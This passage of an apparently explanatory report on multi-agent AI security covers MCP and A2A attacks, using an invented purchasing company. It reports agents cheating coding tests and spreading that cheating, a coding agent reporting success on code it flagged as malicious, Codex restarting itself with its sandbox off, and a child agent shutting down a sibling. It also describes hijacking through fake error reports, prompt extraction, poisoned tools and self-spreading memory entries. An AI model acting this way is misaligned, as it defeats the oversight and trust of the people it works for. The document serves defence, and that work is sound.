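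A company needs its own list of approved servers, because a marketplace listing is weak evidence that anyone has examined a server. Box, a cloud storage company, reports that OX submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP marketplaces and nine accepted it. The company also has to keep its list where agents cannot edit it, or an agent could add a server as Codex did. Even a well-kept list would probably not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the tool was harmless at the time of review.

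To address that gap, the company can install one release of a local server and hold back updates until someone has reviewed them. A remote server is harder to keep at one version because its operator can replace the code at any time. But the company can save the approved tool list, compare it with the current one at every connection, and block any tool whose name, description or inputs have changed. This check would have caught the second description in Invariant's demonstration, though it would not catch a remote server that changed how a tool behaves without changing its description.

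MCP has a notice for changes to the tool list, but each server declares whether it will send one. An attacker can leave it out, so the company has to check for changes itself. Keeping software at fixed versions also creates a backlog when projects release updates every day, and a company that falls behind may keep running software with known flaws.

Isolation can mean restricting the server's program or connecting servers to different agents. A sandbox limits the damage from a malicious local server but, as the WhatsApp case showed, doesn't block the text the server supplies. Connecting the two servers to different agents would have kept the malicious description away from the agent that could send messages. The agents could still influence each other through their messages, including requests that arrive through MCP and continue through A2A.

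A sandbox also has to be outside the agent's control. KIberblick reports that in Forever's test, the sandbox blocked Codex from reaching the network, and Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox turned off. The operating system or a separate machine should enforce the restriction, so that no setting available to the agent can remove it.

Separate credentials limit what an attacker gains from one compromised server. If the invented company's mailbox server and payment service each have their own key, a thief who takes the mailbox key cannot make payments with it. A local server should also run under its own restricted user account, because otherwise it may be able to read the other servers' keys from the disk. These measures would not have protected the WhatsApp user, because the agent sent the chat history with the genuine server's credential. This is another case of a confused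 deputy.

Human approval is the only one of the five in which someone considers whether a particular action makes sense, and it can work. KIberblick credits Claude Code's approval prompt with stopping the attack in half of Forever's attempts. The model may deserve some of that credit, since Markovic notes that Claude Code also often refuses changes that look wrong. Approval works best when it is limited to a few consequential actions and the screen shows facts the approver can check. In the invented company, an employee should approve every change to a supplier's bank details. The screen should take the old and new account numbers directly from the supplier register and the pending request, not from an agent's summary. The employee should then call the supplier on a number the company already had.

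## Checking messages and delegated authority between agents

A company can review every tool connection and still lose money through the messages its agents send each other. In the hypothetical purchasing system, the payments agent cannot open the mailbox, but it acts on information from it. A reviewer has to follow that information from agent to agent and check, at each handoff, what context the receiving agent has about the information and what it is allowed to do with it.

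### How outside text gains authority

Suppose someone emails the invented company a quote for twenty desk chairs and mentions that the supplier has changed banks. The email agent reads the message and sends the orchestrator a summary with the price, the delivery date and the new account number. The orchestrator accepts the quote, then tells the payments agent to update the supplier register and pay. The payments agent has permission to do both, so it updates the register and sends the payment.

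The account number's origin is lost first. The email agent read the number in a message from outside, but its summary gives it as a fact about the supplier. In the orchestrator's instruction, the number looks like the company's own decision.

The purpose of the request is lost too. The employee asked for chairs, and nobody at the company asked for a change to the register. But the payments agent sees only the orchestrator's instruction, so it cannot compare the change with the original request.

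The scope of the request, meaning the limits on what it permits, also gets lost. The employee had a budget for one purchase, but the payments agent's permissions cover every supplier and the whole register. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls this "unverified task propagation", in which components pass tasks along without properly checking their origin, scope or intent.

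The attack in this example needs only a false account number in an email that otherwise looks like an ordinary business letter. The email contains no instructions to a model, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would not flag it. An attacker who also includes instructions may be able to influence which agents act.

### Control-flow hijacking

A system's control flow is the order in which its agents act. In a star, the orchestrator usually decides this order as it goes, based on the specialists' reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that a web page or file can take control of that decision.

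The content that agents produce is distinct from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which an orchestrator relies on to recover from problems. If one specialist cannot open a file, the orchestrator looks for another way to read it. An attacker can exploit this with text that imitates an error report and names a remedy. A specialist reads the false report and passes it on, and the orchestrator assigns the remedy to an agent that can run programs. The specialist has become a confused deputy, making the attacker's request look like another agent's status update.

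The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They tried three of AutoGen's several ways of choosing the next agent, for a total of five orchestration methods. They kept close to the default settings and used four models from 2024, two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 1.5. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The researchers varied the wording of the request and the form of the false error, and ran each combination ten times. They counted an attempt as successful if the system reached the point of running the attacker's program.

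The average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the orchestration method. With one pairing of model and method, every attempt succeeded. Three prompt injection templates from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems.

The results for GPT-4o show that a model's refusals can do little to protect a system. Systems running on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran the harmful program when the user openly asked for it, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request came from a web page.

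The traces help explain the difference. An agent's refusal or warning helps only if the rest of the system has to respect it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to be run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote a version with a note not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

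These rates come from old models in systems without added defences, so they don't predict how often the attack would work today. A more capable orchestrator is not necessarily safer. In a separate CrewAI test of data theft, the attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with its smaller version, whichever of the two models the specialists used. Triedman and colleagues suggest the stronger model was better at completing a multi-step attack.

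They present hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, mainly because the earlier templates failed. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) calls it a variant of prompt injection. That description seems better, since in both cases a model acts on text from someone with no right to instruct it. The experiment does show that testing a system with older injection templates can make it look much safer than it is.

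### Design principles from the Trail of Bits demonstrations

Trail of Bits rebuilt the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit and added several variations. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show what can go wrong but not how often.

In one demonstration, a security check used a model to inspect content from the web, but it didn't cover the web address, which contained the harmful text. In another, one agent could publish a web page that a second agent could read, so the result of one hijack became the input for the next.

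The company concludes that designers should treat every agent as potentially compromised. An agent with powerful permissions should not trust the output of a less privileged agent until something has validated it. Designers should also avoid loops where they can and put security controls in the orchestration layer.

The orchestration layer is the ordinary software that starts agents and delivers their messages, while the orchestrator is an agent run by a model. An attacker may get the model to break a rule in the orchestrator's prompt, but a rule in the delivery software applies no matter what the model writes.

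Under one such rule, the software labels each input with its source, adds to the label as the input moves between agents, and blocks forbidden handoffs. In the invented company, a value labelled as coming from an outside email could not enter the supplier register until an employee confirmed it.

Summaries make this difficult because once the email agent has rewritten a message, the software cannot tell which words came from the supplier. It can label the whole summary as outside content, but then it must also label everything the orchestrator writes after reading the summary, and soon nearly every message has the same label. The invented company could avoid some of this by having ordinary code copy the account number from the email into a separate field, with its own label, so that no model retypes it.

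Loops are also hard to remove completely. The invented email agent writes to suppliers and reads their replies, and each reply gives an outsider another chance to influence it. The company needs that loop to get quotes, but it can limit the number of exchanges per purchase and prevent any reply from adding a supplier or raising a spending limit.

Trail of Bits also advises developers to ask first whether they need several agents. A fixed sequence of ordinary programs, with a model handling only one or two steps, may do the job with fewer handoffs to check.

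### When the user is the attacker

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* covers a legitimate user who tries to get more from a system than it should allow, whereas the user was the victim in the hijacking experiments. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems. The team tested Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building and connecting agents.

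The researchers used an Amazon sample application for managing energy use. It had an orchestrator, which Bedrock calls a supervisor, and three specialists that forecast consumption, advised on solar panels and helped reduce peak demand. They could only type into the chat window, as any customer could. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts, and the researchers left Bedrock's optional safeguards off.

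Bedrock can send every request through the supervisor or let a router send simple requests straight to a specialist. The researchers worked out which arrangement the application used, then found out what specialists it had. The supervisor's prompt prohibited it from revealing its tools or the other agents' names, but when asked indirectly, it described each specialist's work in enough detail for the researchers to infer its purpose. They then got the supervisor to forward their messages, unchanged, to the specialist they chose.

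The specialists paraphrased their own instructions and described their tools, including the inputs each tool required. Finally, the solar panel agent opened a support ticket that granted the attacker a refund and free credits. The designers had intended that tool only for solar panel problems the system could not resolve by itself.

The customer was allowed to ask questions but not to issue refunds. Once the request reached the ticket tool, it carried the specialist's authority instead of the customer's. A more secure design would have the ticket system itself check for a matching charge and require an employee to approve the refund. In the invented purchasing company, a dishonest employee could exploit the same weakness by asking the orchestrator to forward a message word for word to the payments agent.

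Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. When the researchers turned on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. The guardrail screens text separately from the agents' own prompts. Amazon's security team confirmed that the guardrail and an earlier step that checks users' requests both block the attacks if developers configure them properly.

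This is a good reason to turn the safeguards on, since the sample application was exposed without them. But the researchers wrote their attacks for an unprotected system, so the result doesn't show how the guardrail would perform against attacks rewritten to get past it.

### Agents that attract work

Under A2A, an agent may also hand work to an agent that another company runs. To choose one, it relies partly on a model that compares the descriptions in agent cards and tends to pick the most impressive. In 2025 the security company Trustwave showed that an agent can attract tasks that should go elsewhere by overstating its abilities in its card.

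Unlike the fake-agent attack in OWASP's example, described earlier, the one Trustwave found doesn't require copying a genuine agent's identity. An agent can use its real name, prove that it wrote its card and still exaggerate what it can do. If that wins it tasks, whoever controls it receives the data that comes with each one and can send back false results. For example, if the invented company looked for outside agents to compare prices, a supplier could offer one that claimed to cover every product but always recommended that supplier.

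The company can prevent this by listing in advance which agents may do which jobs and enforcing the list in ordinary code. The model then chooses only among tested agents. This sacrifices some of the benefit of A2A, which lets agents find new partners by themselves, but the loss is small for work that involves money or private data.

An outside agent can also manipulate the agent that delegated work to it. PECB, an organisation that certifies security professionals, describes a test in which a malicious remote agent manipulated a financial assistant into buying shares. The remote agent adapted its messages over several exchanges, which made the manipulation harder to detect. The user never saw those exchanges and did not approve the purchase. Checking each message separately might miss such an attack, so the final action needs its own approval.

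Antipov (2026), in *«Агент против агента»*, reported in August that one AI bot had deceived another outside the laboratory and almost compromised a Google code repository.

### Protocol pivoting

In the invented company, a request can arrive as an email through MCP and continue as a task for the payments agent through A2A. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, calls an attack along such a route "protocol pivoting". The attacker enters through one protocol and exploits the trust between agents to reach something available only through another.

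Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) presents this as a new class of attack and describes three scenarios. In the first, a request that enters through MCP gains privileges when an agent delegates it through A2A. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A and so gains influence over MCP tools. In the third, a chain of prompt injections lets text from one protocol affect what an agent does in another.

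The idea attracted wider attention in October 2026, when Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin said five US federal servers still had open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

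The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider who cannot reach a company's internal network gets one of the company's servers to send a request there. In these cases an agent gave an MCP server all or part of a web address, and the server used it without checking where it led. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One accepted only approved sites, but the other, according to Mohiuddin, fetched from any address it received.

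Google fixed the flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases and credited Mohiuddin with reporting it. The new version checks addresses against lists of allowed and blocked ranges. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Google's severity score as 8.0 out of 10, which counts as high. Google classified the flaw as server-side request forgery, an existing category, and named a malicious prompt as one way to trigger it.

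In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that, if so, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. The five fixes support that prediction, at least for request forgery, but they are much weaker evidence for protocol pivoting. Request forgery needs only one protocol, and the changes Google and Weaviate made restrict where their software can send requests. Neither change concerns how one agent delegates work to another.

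In June, Mohiuddin submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), describes protocol pivoting more cautiously, as a "lateral-movement pattern" that needs further analysis. Lateral movement is an established term for an attacker's progress from one part of a network to another.

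The attack combines prompt injection, request forgery and a confused deputy, all of which are old. Mohiuddin usefully argues that the team running the whole system has to fix the combination. Google can correct how its server handles addresses, but not a customer's system in which the next agent inherits the first agent's trust, because no single product contains that mistake. The team has to look for it, and a separate review of each protocol may miss it.

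To prevent request forgery, the draft recommends that a server check the IP address behind a URL at the moment it connects, because the domain name can point to a different address after an earlier check. The server should not follow redirects by default, and the operating system should limit which networks the server can reach in case its own check fails. In the invented company, this advice applies first to the research agent's tool for reading web pages.

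### Whose identity reaches the final system

When the hypothetical payments agent calls the payment service, the service has to decide whether to accept the request. It usually relies on a token, a piece of data that stands for a set of permissions. Many systems use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a cinema ticket, so the service can't tell from the token alone whether the holder should have it.

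In May 2026 the NSA warned that MCP did not define how to tie a session to an identity and that many implementations had no authentication. MCP's optional authorization relied on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, but the protocol set no requirements for renewing or cancelling tokens. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the July 2026 revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems at each end of a connection. Developers therefore still have to choose whose token to send with a request.

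| Token the payment service receives | What the service can tell | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own token, passed from agent to agent | Which employee the request is for | Any agent that handles the token can do whatever the employee may do |
| The payments agent's token | Which agent is asking | The employee's limits disappear, and every request looks equally authorised |
| A new token for this purchase | The employee, the agent and the permitted payment | The company needs a service that issues such tokens, and the payment service has to enforce their limits |

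Another flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox could leak either the user's token or the toolbox's own service-account token, depending on the configuration, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The service-account token had broader access, so leaking it could expose more data. The data at risk included protected health information.

A token for one purchase limits the damage best. It might allow a single payment of up to €3,000 to one registered supplier and expire after an hour. A thief could do little with it. It also wouldn't let the payments agent change the supplier's bank details, so the agent could not combine that change with a payment, as it did in the chair example.

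When a request passes through several agents, the company also needs to know who passed it to whom. HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, describes a chain of identities that starts with the user and continues through each agent to the tool. Each agent adds its own identity without replacing earlier ones. Separate software checks the chain, and the logs keep the whole chain instead of only the final token. An investigator can then trace a payment back to the employee whose request started it, and an administrator can cancel one agent's access without shutting down the others.

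In the chair example, the chain of identities would correctly list the employee, the orchestrator, the payments agent and the payment service. It would omit the person who supplied the false account number, because that person never delegated anything. Provenance therefore has to cover the information behind an action as well as who asked for it.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are a common proposal for securing messages between agents. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the contents of a message, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if the message has changed or was signed with a different key, so a valid signature proves that someone with the sender's key signed those exact contents.

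The following table applies this to the invented purchasing company.

| What happens | Does checking the signature catch it? |
|---|---|
| A fake agent poses as the email agent | Yes, unless it has the email agent's key |
| Someone changes the account number between two agents | Yes |
| Someone resends last week's payment instruction | Only if the signed message includes a unique number or an expiry time that the receiver checks |
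| The email agent passes on a false account number | No |
| The orchestrator confuses two suppliers | No |
| An attacker controls the email agent and its key | No |

Signing messages would probably not have stopped the hijacking that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated. They assumed that the attacker controlled none of the agents, so every harmful message came from a genuine agent and would have carried a valid signature. Signing could make matters worse if developers took a valid signature as a reason to skip other checks.

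According to *MCP Doesn't Stand For "Many Critical Problems"*, an article from the research and advisory company Forrester, signing and verifying the information agents share makes tampering harder but slows the system down. The article adds that false or outdated information can still spread unless the system validates it and can undo its effects.

Summaries limit signatures in the same way they limit labels. If a supplier signs its quote, the signature covers the supplier's exact words, not the email agent's summary of them. The email agent can sign the summary, but that signature proves only who wrote the summary.

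The receiver must still check message content. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. For the invented company, this means replacing the orchestrator's free-text instruction with a form with fixed fields for supplier, order number, amount and employee. The payment service can then compare the order with the one the employee approved and take the account number from the supplier register.

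Signatures are more useful when they cover a person's decision. Suppose an employee confirms the supplier's new account number by phone. The company's approval system can then sign a record of the supplier, the number, the date and the employee's name. The supplier register accepts a change only with such a record, whichever agents passed on the request. It rejects a number that an agent altered, because the signature no longer matches, and one that an agent invented, because no signed record exists. The employee can still make a mistake on the call, but an email alone can no longer change the account the company pays.

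## Checking shared memory, new agents and spread

A false statement in an email can influence a purchase long after the company has dealt with it. In the invented purchasing company, suppose a supplier writes that it always receives payment in advance. The email agent repeats this in its summary, and the orchestrator saves it to a notes file that all the agents can read. Six months later, the records agent looks up the supplier for a different order and reports advance payment as the company's usual terms. The records agent has never seen the email, and deleting the email now would leave the note in place.

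The same thing can happen whenever an agent writes to a memory, plan or file that another agent reads later. Checking messages between agents during the later run won't catch it, because that run contains no message from the supplier.

### What to check in each store

The inventory lists who can write to each store, who reads it, how long entries last and whether agents copy them. A reviewer then has to compare the inventory with what the system does.

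Anyone who can influence an agent that writes to a store can indirectly write to that store. The supplier has no access to the notes file, but its claim reached it through two agents. To find such routes, the reviewer can send the mailbox a harmless email that mentions a made-up product name, let the agents finish their work, and search every store for that name.

The reviewer should find out which shared memory files an agent opens only when it needs them and which ones the software loads every time the agent starts. An entry in a file that is loaded at every start affects every job the agent does.

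Notes about a single purchase can expire when the goods arrive. Information needed for longer, such as payment terms, should have a review date and a named employee who confirms it.

Each entry in shared memory needs an identifier for its source, and any summary based on the entry has to keep that identifier. Otherwise, a company that finds one false note can't tell which other notes came from the same email. It needs to know this to clean up after an attack. Yang and colleagues found that researchers had studied such cleanup much less than how attacks spread.

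### The 2024 simulations

In 2024 two research teams simulated how far one planted item could spread from agent to agent. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used up to one million agents. The agents had different names and personalities, but all ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles images as well as text. Each agent kept a private memory of its recent chats and an album of recent images.

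In every round, the simulation paired its million agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image so that agents would choose it whatever the topic and then produce harmful text, and they put it in one agent's album. Within 27 to 31 rounds, the image had reached nearly all the agents without further action by the researchers.

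Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an image would die out. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. Let *β* be the chance that a carrier passes it on when it questions an agent without it, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for example because newer images push it out of the album. The share of carriers then changes at this rate:

*βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

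The first term covers new carriers and is divided by two because each chat involves two agents but can add only one carrier. The second term covers agents that lose the image. When *c* is small, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so the image spreads only if *β* is greater than 2*γ*. The share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. For example, if carriers pass the image on 60% of the time and lose it 10% of the time, two-thirds of the agents end up with it. If they instead lose it 30% of the time, it disappears.

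A larger population gives little protection. If carriers always pass the image on and never lose it, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. Keeping fewer images raises *γ*, so limiting how long entries last can slow or stop the spread. But Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied planted text that instructs each agent to copy it to the next. Their first experiment used chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the first agent read a document containing the text. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the self-copying text's success rate fell by about 20%. Under the same restriction, planted text without the copying instruction rarely compromised more than two agents. Limiting what agents can see therefore worked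 much better against ordinary injections than against self-copying ones.

Their second experiment was a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs. Before each reply, the software retrieved three of the agent's memories, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A model scored importance from 1 to 10, and it gave the planted text an average of 1.94. The text died out after about three turns. The researchers then changed the text to influence the scoring model as well, and the text's score rose to 10. This version reached all the agents, in 4.7 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. A reviewer should also check how the software chooses which memories to retrieve, and whether an entry's text can affect its ranking.

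### Later work on spread

The agents in these simulations ran on models that are now old, and many had little to do except talk. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested newer models with more realistic memory in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They studied ideas that get agents to adopt them and pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as AI supremacy over people.

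In one setting, two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation. Only their files remained, so an idea lasted until the next meeting only if it was in a file. The researchers developed effective messages by repeatedly having a model rewrite them and keeping the versions that spread best.

Some ideas survived ten such meetings largely intact. Others kept spreading but changed as each agent reworded them, until little of the original was left. Agents passed on a planted request for some action in 55% of attempts when they had saved it in the file the software loaded at every start, compared with 17% when they had saved it elsewhere. Agents that saved it elsewhere often didn't mention it at their next meeting.

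Resistance varied between models, and a more capable model was not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the planted requests even when they were in its own instruction file, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread the requests less, mostly because the task distracted them. In a separate test with six coding agents, ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate.

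The simplest and most effective defence was a paragraph in the agents' instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas. It stopped the spread even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past it. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. They call the risk real but currently limited, a more cautious conclusion than the 2024 simulations alone would suggest.

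### What new agents inherit

Some agents can create other agents to do part of their work. The new agent, or child, may start with a copy of its parent's memory, including anything an attacker has planted there. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined this risk in three open-source frameworks (OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero), assuming that an attacker had already compromised one agent.

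They found four failures and demonstrated each on OpenClaw, using mostly default settings but with command-line access turned on.

The first was unrestricted inheritance. The researchers gave the main agent a rule to open a certain file whenever a particular word came up. The main agent then created a child agent to tell jokes about history. When the researchers used the word with the child, it opened the file, although nobody had told it about the rule. A malicious instruction could pass the same way to every child, and then to the children's own children.

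Child agents also received far more tools than they needed. One was able to run a disguised program and set it to restart at every login, even though its initial instructions had nothing to do with running programs.

Agents can also act on outdated information. A child agent works from a copy made when it started, so it may keep following a malicious instruction after someone has removed that instruction from the parent. Shared files can cause a similar problem. In the researchers' test, the main agent checked a file and recorded it as safe while another agent was changing it, and the record stayed the same after the change.

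Finally, the researchers asked a child agent that reported Bitcoin prices to shut down another child, and it did so without permission from their parent. An attacker could use this to shut down an agent that was monitoring the others.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the failures with models from five other companies, which suggests that changing the model would not fix them. Hermes and Agent Zero passed on less because their child agents start with instructions for one role instead of a full copy of the parent's context. They also have no long-running children like the one that shut down its sibling in OpenClaw. But corrections don't reach a child that is already working, and neither framework enforces a list of permitted tools for each role. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so an update could remove the advantage.

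Cai and colleagues propose that a child agent should receive only the parts of memory its role requires, and that ordinary software should limit it to a fixed list of permissions, all of which its parent also has. A shared log would record withdrawn information, and the child would check the log before acting. Choosing the right parts of memory depends on labelling information correctly when an agent first stores it, a problem they leave for future work.

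Suppose the invented company's orchestrator could create a temporary agent to compare five quotes. That agent would need the quotes and the buying criteria, but not the notes file or access to the payments agent. The company should also record which agent created it, what it received and when it has to stop.

### Spread without an attacker

Bad behaviour can spread between agents even when no outsider is attacking the system. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, recording the design and predictions before each one began. The experiments covered six models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

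Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, and an automatic check marked each submission as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

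Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record and showed other agents a method that worked. Of the agents that saw it, 34% went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating sharply, but 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

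Cheating could also carry over to another task. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

Vaid also studied spread on a larger scale, in 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the check had accepted it. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, along with 64 agents that always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But no agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

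Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models in a way that led the models to cheat on coding tests, then had other models work with them. Cheating spread through shared code, shared memory and written plans. In some chains it continued after the model that first cheated had left, and the comments justifying the cheating became more persuasive as agents rewrote the code.

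Hu and colleagues derived a condition for the growth of cheating, similar to the one for Agent Smith. A small amount of cheating grows when *kθ*/*u* is greater than 1, where *k* is the number of earlier submissions each agent sees, *θ* is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and *u* is its chance of passing honestly after seeing none. With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 10%, cheating grows if agents solve 25% of problems honestly, because the ratio is 2, and shrinks if they solve 80%, because the ratio is about 0.6. Cheating therefore spreads more easily on hard tasks, where agents produce fewer honest solutions.

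Several models acting as orchestrators also gave more tasks to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it, because the cheating agent had a better record of passing tests. An orchestrator that doesn't cheat can therefore still increase the other agents' exposure to cheating.

### What these experiments show about deployed systems

Vaid's strongest causal evidence comes from experiments that changed only the shared record. Without an accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, along with 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. Adding one raised those shares to 96%, 58% and 86%. The 94% and 44% figures that group agents by what their teammates happened to do are weaker evidence of cause, because some problems may have tempted all the agents more than others.

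These numbers don't measure how often agents cheat in deployed systems. Every task was a programming problem whose tests agents couldn't pass honestly, whereas most real tests are probably correct. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. About 80% of the agents, including all those in the networks, ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in the study by Hu and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in up to 85% of its submissions after seeing a cheating agent's code, while GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%. GPT-5.5 cheated more often when it could retry after a failed test, so a trial that covers only first attempts can miss this cheating. A company therefore can't assume that all of one developer's models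 are safe, or rely on a ranking based on someone else's tasks.

There is still little evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents will interact at scale. But the experiments show that a company can test its agents separately, find that they rarely cheat, and still have a problem when the agents share their work.

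### Why agreement may add little evidence

Having several agents check the same answer helps most when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each wrongly approve a bad quote 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each agent's errors come from a weakness in the model they share, all three approve it at least 5% of the time, or about 50 times as often.

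Agents that run on the same model are therefore not independent witnesses. The altered image in *Agent Smith* worked on nearly every agent, despite their different names and personalities, because they all ran on LLaVA-1.5. A shared prompt, search tool or false document can also lead agents on different models to make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on agreement between such agents, but they don't measure how much evidence it adds.

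Agents that read each other's work before answering are even less independent. In Vaid's networks, someone who only counted the submissions that passed the tests would have mistaken the spread of cheating for growing agreement on a correct solution. It is better to have each agent answer before it sees the others' work, and to check at least one answer against a source that none of the agents supplied.

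Creating new agents can also distort a vote. A classical result in computer science guarantees a reliable group decision only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Two compromised agents out of seven are within that limit. If one of them creates a child that inherits the compromise and can vote, three out of eight are compromised, which exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a system has to define what counts as a participant, and how much trust a new agent inherits, before it can rely on such a limit.

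### Choosing between private and shared memory

Each agent can keep a private memory, whose contents the others learn only through messages, or several agents can share one memory. Each arrangement makes some problems easier to handle and others harder.

| | Private memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| How a false entry reaches other agents | An agent has to send it to them | They read it directly from the store |
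| Where to look for it | In every agent's store and in the messages between them | In one store, and in anything agents copied from it |
| How corrections reach agents | Someone has to update each store | Agents get the new version the next time they read the store |
| Effect on independent checking | Agents can reach their own conclusions first | Agents may see one another's answers before giving their own |
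| Main cost | Agents repeat work and may hold conflicting facts | One bad writer can affect every reader |

Private memory slows direct spread but doesn't prevent it. The agents in both *Agent Smith* and the simulated town had private memories, and the planted items still reached nearly all of them through conversation. Shared memory is easier to inspect and correct if the company controls who writes to it. The company has to test its whole system to measure how much either choice changes the rate of misuse.

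The invented company could use both. Each agent would keep private working notes that the software deletes when a purchase ends. Confirmed facts, such as a supplier's payment terms, would go in a shared store that every agent can read but none can change. An agent could propose an entry, but the software would add it only after an employee had compared it with the signed contract. Each entry would include its source and review date. The software would then delete the supplier's claim about advance payment with the email agent's notes, unless the contract supported it.

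## Testing the whole system rather than each agent

The checks described so far examine one part of a system at a time, such as a tool connection, a message or a memory store. The invented purchasing company could complete all of them and still not know how often its agents, working together, would pay a false account number. To find out, it has to run the whole system, from the incoming email to the payment, and count how often that happens.

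### Why agents that pass their own tests can fail together

Software engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites research from the 1990s and 2000s on components that worked correctly on their own but behaved incompatibly when combined.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that testing AI agents separately can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. The proof needs only three capabilities, the third of which requires the other two. If one agent has the first capability and another has the second, neither can reach the third alone, but together they can. Suppose the invented company moved register edits to the records agent and left payments with the payments agent. Neither agent could then send money to a new account alone, so each would pass a test for that, but an orchestrator could still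 get it done by giving each of them half the job. Finding out how often such systems fail requires experiments.

### The same model in thirteen arrangements

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied how the agents were arranged while keeping the model and tasks the same. The attacker was a malicious user who asked the system to do something harmful but could not alter the models or code.

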